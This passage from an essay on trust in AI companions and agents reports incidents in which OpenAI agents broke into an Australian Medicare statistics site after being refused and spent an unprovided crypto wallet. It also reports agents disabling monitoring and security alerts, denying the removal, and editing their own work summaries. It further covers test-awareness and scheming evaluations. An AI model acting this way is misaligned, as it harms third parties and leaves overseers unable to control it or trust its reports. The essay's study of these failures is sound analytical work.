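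Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. An archive would suit a user who thinks of her companion as a shared history, but it would not help the user who thinks Rui exists only in GPT-4o unless OpenAI also kept the model running or let someone else run it.

No company can responsibly promise never to change a companion, because it may discover that the companion is encouraging someone to harm himself. But it can say in advance which dangers would justify a sudden change. A "safety" exception that only the company interprets would give users little protection, so someone outside the company should be able to review its use.

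Soulmate's closure also shows that a promise about a companion may not outlast the service that runs it. For the promise to be worth relying on, a company would have to set aside money for an orderly closure, let users delete their chats before any sale, and bind the buyer to the original privacy terms. It would also need a record of keeping such promises when doing so was expensive. A user could then reasonably plan on having the same companion next month, but not for life, even if she had bought a lifetime subscription.

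## AI agents that act on their own: when a system's aims begin to matter

A companion chatbot mostly talks, and its user can read everything it writes to her, but an AI agent also acts. Someone who asks an agent to research a country's medical spending or tidy up a program gets back a result and perhaps a short summary. While producing that result, the agent may have made hundreds of choices she never saw, including choices about what her instruction allowed.

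Someone who gives an AI agent a task depends on its discretion, much as parents depend on a babysitter's. The agent can overstep its task, like a babysitter who paints the nursery purple. Baier thinks that normal people pick up on cues about the limits of a task. For example, a friend who hears about your troubles knows that you want her to listen, not to deal with their cause without asking you.

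A list of rules could not easily replace these cues. Baier imagines walking into lonely library stacks, trusting the strangers there to leave her alone. If some books began to topple and a stranger shoved her out of the way, she would be grateful, even though he had not left her alone. But she does not trust strangers to do whatever they sincerely think is good for her, such as seizing her from behind to teach her to be more careful.

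Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Her reason is that only things with wills can have goodwill. Her examples of artificial agents are firms and government bodies. The remark therefore leaves open whether an AI agent is an agent in her sense or a piece of machinery, and the industry's use of the word "agent" does not settle the question.

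An AI agent can have aims in a weaker sense that doesn't require feelings. It keeps working towards a result, and when something blocks one way of getting there, it looks for another. A satnav does this when the driver misses a turning, but it can only choose among roads, whereas an agent can choose among all the actions it can take with a computer, most of which its user may not have thought of.

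### What OpenAI's agents did

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent went to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it broke in and retrieved both public and non-public data. The site had refused some of its requests, but the agent "didn't accept no for an answer", Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said (Jose and Thomas, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*, 2026).

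The harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

A lawyer can catch a chatbot's mistaken legal citations by checking them. But the agent's figures on medical spending might have been correct, and checking them against official figures would not have revealed the breach. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a milder case. A model had worked out an answer about the sizes of lakes, and the user wanted a source, so the model uploaded a file to cite without telling the user.

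In October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened the monitoring meant to catch such behaviour. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an ABC News story published by The Pulse of NH, reports that both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

A researcher told an agent not to post messages in Slack, a workplace chat service, while searching it for staff feedback. The agent mistakenly treated this as a reason to stop automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that a subagent, a second agent helping with the task, had at first warned against silencing the alerts. Afterwards, the main agent told the researcher that it had sent no messages but didn't mention the alerts, which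 the researcher most needed to know about.

In the other case, an agent was copying part of a program from an existing version. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor, but it passed this requirement to its subagent in looser words, and the two agents removed the monitor to match the existing version. When the user asked the agent directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

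### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were trying to finish their tasks and removed whatever was in the way, without aiming to escape monitoring in particular. The company also said that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". It wants to find out whether its models fail to understand why monitoring matters or tend to evade it.

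OpenAI plans to test agents on pairs of tasks. For example, two coding jobs might be identical except that a safety monitor is in the way in one and a tool for counting visitors in the other. An agent that removes mostly monitors has a more worrying fault than one that is careless and removes both equally often. OpenAI also plans to restart agents repeatedly from the same point to see how they continue, and to examine the models' internal activity.

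The answer matters to users because the two faults need different remedies. Clearer instructions may fix a misunderstanding, but an agent that tends to avoid monitoring would probably find a pretext in those too. The second case is worrying on either reading because the agent started with a clear instruction. Its false denial is also harder to explain as persistence, because it had finished the work by then.

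Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's explanation of how such behaviour might arise. In one kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader does not detect cheating, the training rewards that too. This explanation fits a case in which a model got past a government website's controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data without permission, and the grader did not consistently flag the problem.

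If Bengio is right, a model could come to behave like this without wanting anything in the way a thief wants money, only because getting the answer had scored better than accepting a refusal. Forlini reports another case, in which a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. The model questioned whether it had permission to use the money, reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned", and spent some of them to complete its task.

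OpenAI had published reports of 19 such incidents by mid-October, many of which it discovered only months after they happened. It warns that the reports do not show how often its models misbehave. The reports are good evidence that an agent can treat a limit as an obstacle to get around, but not that a typical user's agent will.

### Competence and alignment

Two years before these incidents, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, which develop AI assistants themselves, considered when users can justifiably trust assistants that act for them. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* argues that this requires evidence of *competence*, the ability to do what the assistant is supposed to do, and *alignment*, acting in line with the user's values and interests. The researchers apply both conditions to the developer as well, because an assistant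 is unlikely to be aligned with its users unless the developer has the skill and the motives to make it so.

Their best example is an assistant that books holidays. The user thinks of it as a friend who knows what she likes, but it is more likely to choose hotels and airlines that have paid its developer for access to her. It may never get a date or a price wrong, so a user who judged it by its accuracy would think it excellent.

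Here is how the four conditions apply to the Medicare breach.

| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | High. It got into a system that had refused it | Poor. It took actions that OpenAI says it did not intend |
| OpenAI | Mixed. It found the breach itself, but nearly two months later | Mixed. It reported the breach, but only about a month after recording it |

The agent's competence made the effects of its poor alignment worse, since a weaker agent would have given up when the site blocked it. Users naturally give an agent more to do as it becomes more capable, but this is sensible only if its alignment improves too.

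The two conditions can be hard to separate. OpenAI is mainly unsure which condition failed in its monitoring incidents. An agent that doesn't understand why a monitor matters lacks a kind of competence, while one that looks for reasons to remove it is misaligned.

Another difficulty is that Manzini and colleagues' conditions for justified trust mention only users' values and interests, although they recognise that assistants will have to deal with other people too. The Australian government was not using OpenAI's agent, just as the couple beside the parked car in Florida had never relied on Autopilot. An agent could be perfectly aligned with a user who wanted the figures by any means. If people other than users are to live alongside these agents, the agents must respect their refusals as well.

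Manzini and colleagues want evidence from the assistant's design, the developer's practices and outside bodies, but most of the evidence about these incidents comes from OpenAI. The timing of the Medicare notice is an exception, because the Australian government released emails and messages about it at a senator's request. Information Age reports that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August and wrote to the responsible agency on 10 September. OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, and the agency took almost 36 hours to notice it.

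Manzini and colleagues accept that an AI system has no motives or commitments and so cannot truly betray anyone. They still speak of trust because trust involves uncertainty and AI systems are hard to predict. That is a weak reason, since a climber can also be uncertain whether an old rope will hold. Their alignment condition is a better reason, because it makes sense to ask whether an AI system is aligned with a person's interests, but not whether a rope is.

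### What a clean record shows

A driverless car's record supports relying on it only in conditions like those it has already driven in. For an AI agent, the relevant conditions may include what it could gain by breaking a rule and whether it believes it is being observed. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares a deceptive model to a stock trader who breaks the law and hides the evidence. To outsiders, he looks as law-abiding as an honest trader and more successful.

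A calculation shows how much this can weaken a good record. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new agent has a hidden fault. An agent with the fault oversteps its limits in 1 of every 100 tasks in which it takes itself to be unobserved, and behaves perfectly otherwise. An agent without the fault never oversteps. The company sets the agent 1,000 test tasks, and it passes them all. If *q* is the chance that a faulty agent would pass them all, then by Bayes' rule

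chance that this agent is faulty = 0.1q ÷ (0.1q + 0.9)

The value of q depends on how many of the tests the agent recognises as tests.

| Tests the agent recognises | Chance that a faulty agent passes all 1,000 (q) | Chance that this agent is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | 0.0005% |
| 900 | 37% | 4% |
| 990 | 90% | 9% |
| All | 100% | 10% |

The perfect score almost rules out the fault if the agent recognises none of the tests. But if it recognises all of them, the company has learned nothing about the fault, and more tests of the same kind would not help.

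Researchers do not know where real models belong in this table. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, measured how often models deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to a task. They then trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about rules against such behaviour before acting. The rate fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in the other. But OpenAI warned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests. Some of the improvement could therefore come from models behaving well only when they think they are being tested, which would move them down the table.

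The same doubt applies to newer models. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. About a month later, an agent based on Astra removed the monitor and denied having done so. This is consistent with the earlier result, because Astra still received some flags in the simulation. However, OpenAI acknowledged that the model's awareness of being tested limits what the results can show. Transformer also quotes the company as saying that it would probably fail to catch Astra if the model secretly underperformed on tests.

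Bad test results are easier to interpret than good ones, because a deceptive agent would have little reason to look deceptive. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, OpenAI cancelled the launch of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because it was more deceptive than its predecessors in internal tests.

One way around the problem is to monitor agents during real work. This works only if the agents don't interfere with the monitor, so the October incidents matter more than their immediate effects suggest.

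### Whether good values carry over

No company can test an agent in every situation it will meet. Parents can't anticipate everything a babysitter will face either, so they look for someone who understands what looking after a child involves and will apply that understanding to situations they haven't mentioned, rather than trying to write a rule for each one. Developers similarly want an agent's good conduct to carry over to situations that its training did not include.

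Suppose a developer tests a model on fictional ethical dilemmas that the model itself faces. If the developer trains it on similar dilemmas, its score may improve while its conduct elsewhere stays the same, as with a pupil who has memorised past exam papers. If the developer instead trains it only to advise people about their dilemmas, and its own conduct on the test also improves, it is more likely to have learned something general. Even then, the model might recognise a fictional dilemma as a test, so a good score would not guarantee good conduct in a long coding job.

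A model may learn more from reasons than from examples of the right answer. The 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research is encouraging because the models learned to reason about rules and then behaved better across varied tests. However, OpenAI reported that rare but serious failures remained.

Manzini and colleagues point out that some surprising behaviours stay unknown until someone gives a model a new kind of input or trains it further for a particular purpose. A user cannot easily tell how far her agent's training carries over to new situations. Polite and scrupulous behaviour in conversation is only weak evidence of what a model will do when it has access to her files.

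### Whether an agent is still a tool

Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, argue that talk of trust and trustworthiness is misplaced for AI, and for voice assistants in particular. Someone could extend this view to agents and say that an agent's "aim" is just a convenient description of how complicated software behaves. OpenAI's remedies fit this view, since they are much like the guards that engineers put on machines. It has given an automatic reviewer specific instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring, and it plans to automatically shut down any work that does not meet its monitoring requirements.

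Things that are not agents can also behave differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, and nobody concluded that the cars had aims. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, so investigators could find out from them what it was for. Nobody at OpenAI wrote an instruction to remove monitors, so the company has to work out from its agents' behaviour why they did it.

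The tool view rightly advises users to give an agent only the access it needs, keep copies of anything it could destroy, and complain to the company if it does damage. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* recommends that developers who use its models keep human approval for consequential actions, because monitoring can miss problems. But users should also ask how an agent will act when it thinks no one is watching. The tool view does not prompt this question, because a person buying a tool such as a drill has reason to ask how often it breaks but not how it acts unobserved.

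The rival view is that depending on an agent calls for something like trust. Its supporters can draw on Jones's later account, on which a trustworthy person treats the fact that others are counting on her as a compelling reason. The agents in October considered whether to keep the safeguards, but a routine instruction was enough to outweigh them, and it would not so easily outweigh a compelling reason. Jones's account therefore describes the fault quite well, and applying it doesn't require settling whether the agents feel anything.

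However, trust between people is a poor model for how users should treat agents. Trusting a person involves leaving them free to let you down, and a user who gave an agent this freedom to show her trust would be taking a foolish risk. A babysitter also has a reputation to lose and can make amends, but being angry with an agent will not recover a user's lost files.

It is more sensible to assess an agent's conduct, as one would a babysitter's, and to limit the harm it can do, as one would with a dangerous machine. Users can check whether an agent stops when a system refuses its request, and whether it reports overstepping. An agent that finishes 95 per cent of its tasks and admits when it oversteps may be better to depend on than one that finishes 99 per cent and hides it. Users should still restrict what either agent can access. Calling this dependence trust would add little, and on Hawley's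 account it would be a mistake unless the agent can make commitments of its own. The company can make commitments, such as promising to report breaches promptly.

### What a user needs to judge an agent's work

Human approval protects a user only if she understands what she is approving. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, a paper on delegating work to AI, Lumbroso (2026) notes that several coding agents ask people to approve commands whose consequences they cannot realistically assess in the time they have. Lumbroso calls an approval a rubber stamp if the person would have given it whatever the content.

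Adding an explanation to an AI's recommendation may not help people judge it. Lumbroso cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether or not it was correct. In other research, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or noticed an inconsistency. An explanation is useful when it contains something the reader could check and find to be false.

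Lumbroso therefore proposes that an agent should record, for every consequential choice, what would have made it choose differently. A full record would also list the options, the choice, the reason for it, and how confident the agent was. The agent that removed the monitor told the user only that the work was done. It might instead have recorded that it removed the monitor because the version it was copying had none, and that it would have kept the monitor if monitoring had been compulsory. A user who knew that monitoring *was* compulsory would then have seen the mistake at once, without reading any code.

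Of course, an agent can also write a false record. Lumbroso's answer is a test in two parts:

1. Someone who has seen only the record predicts what the agent would do if one detail of the task were different.
2. The same model then does the original task and the altered one afresh, without seeing the record, and the tester compares its choices with the prediction.

In the example, the altered task would state that monitoring is compulsory. If the model then kept the monitor, that would support the reason given in the record. If it removed the monitor again, that reason may be wrong, although the model's behaviour might also vary from one run to the next. Lumbroso has not yet run this test on any case. The test also has the problem of observation, since a model that recognised it as a test might behave better than it had at work.

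Even people who believe in good records find them hard to write. An audit of ten recorded conditions in Lumbroso's own projects found that all ten described what would be lost by reversing the decision, and none described what would justify reversing it. Reading "We would lose a week" doesn't help anyone judge whether the decision was right.

Users can also help by giving the reason for an instruction. Lumbroso points out that an agent that doesn't know the purpose of an order cannot tell which departures from its wording would serve that purpose. If the researcher had explained that the ban on messages was meant to avoid bothering the staff who had given feedback, it would have been clearer that the ban did not cover the security alerts. Such an explanation would help with a misunderstanding, but not with an agent that was looking for an excuse.

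For the same reason, a user should not settle questions about an agent's conduct by asking the agent. The user who asked about the monitor could have looked for it in the finished program, or asked a colleague to look. What an agent does on other people's websites leaves no trace in the finished work, so the user needs a log that the agent cannot alter. ITPro reports that OpenAI found 27 instances of an unreleased model editing the summaries it used to continue its work. Without an independent log, a user has only the agent's own account of how it got its results, and she would be wise to limit its tasks and access so that it could do little harm.
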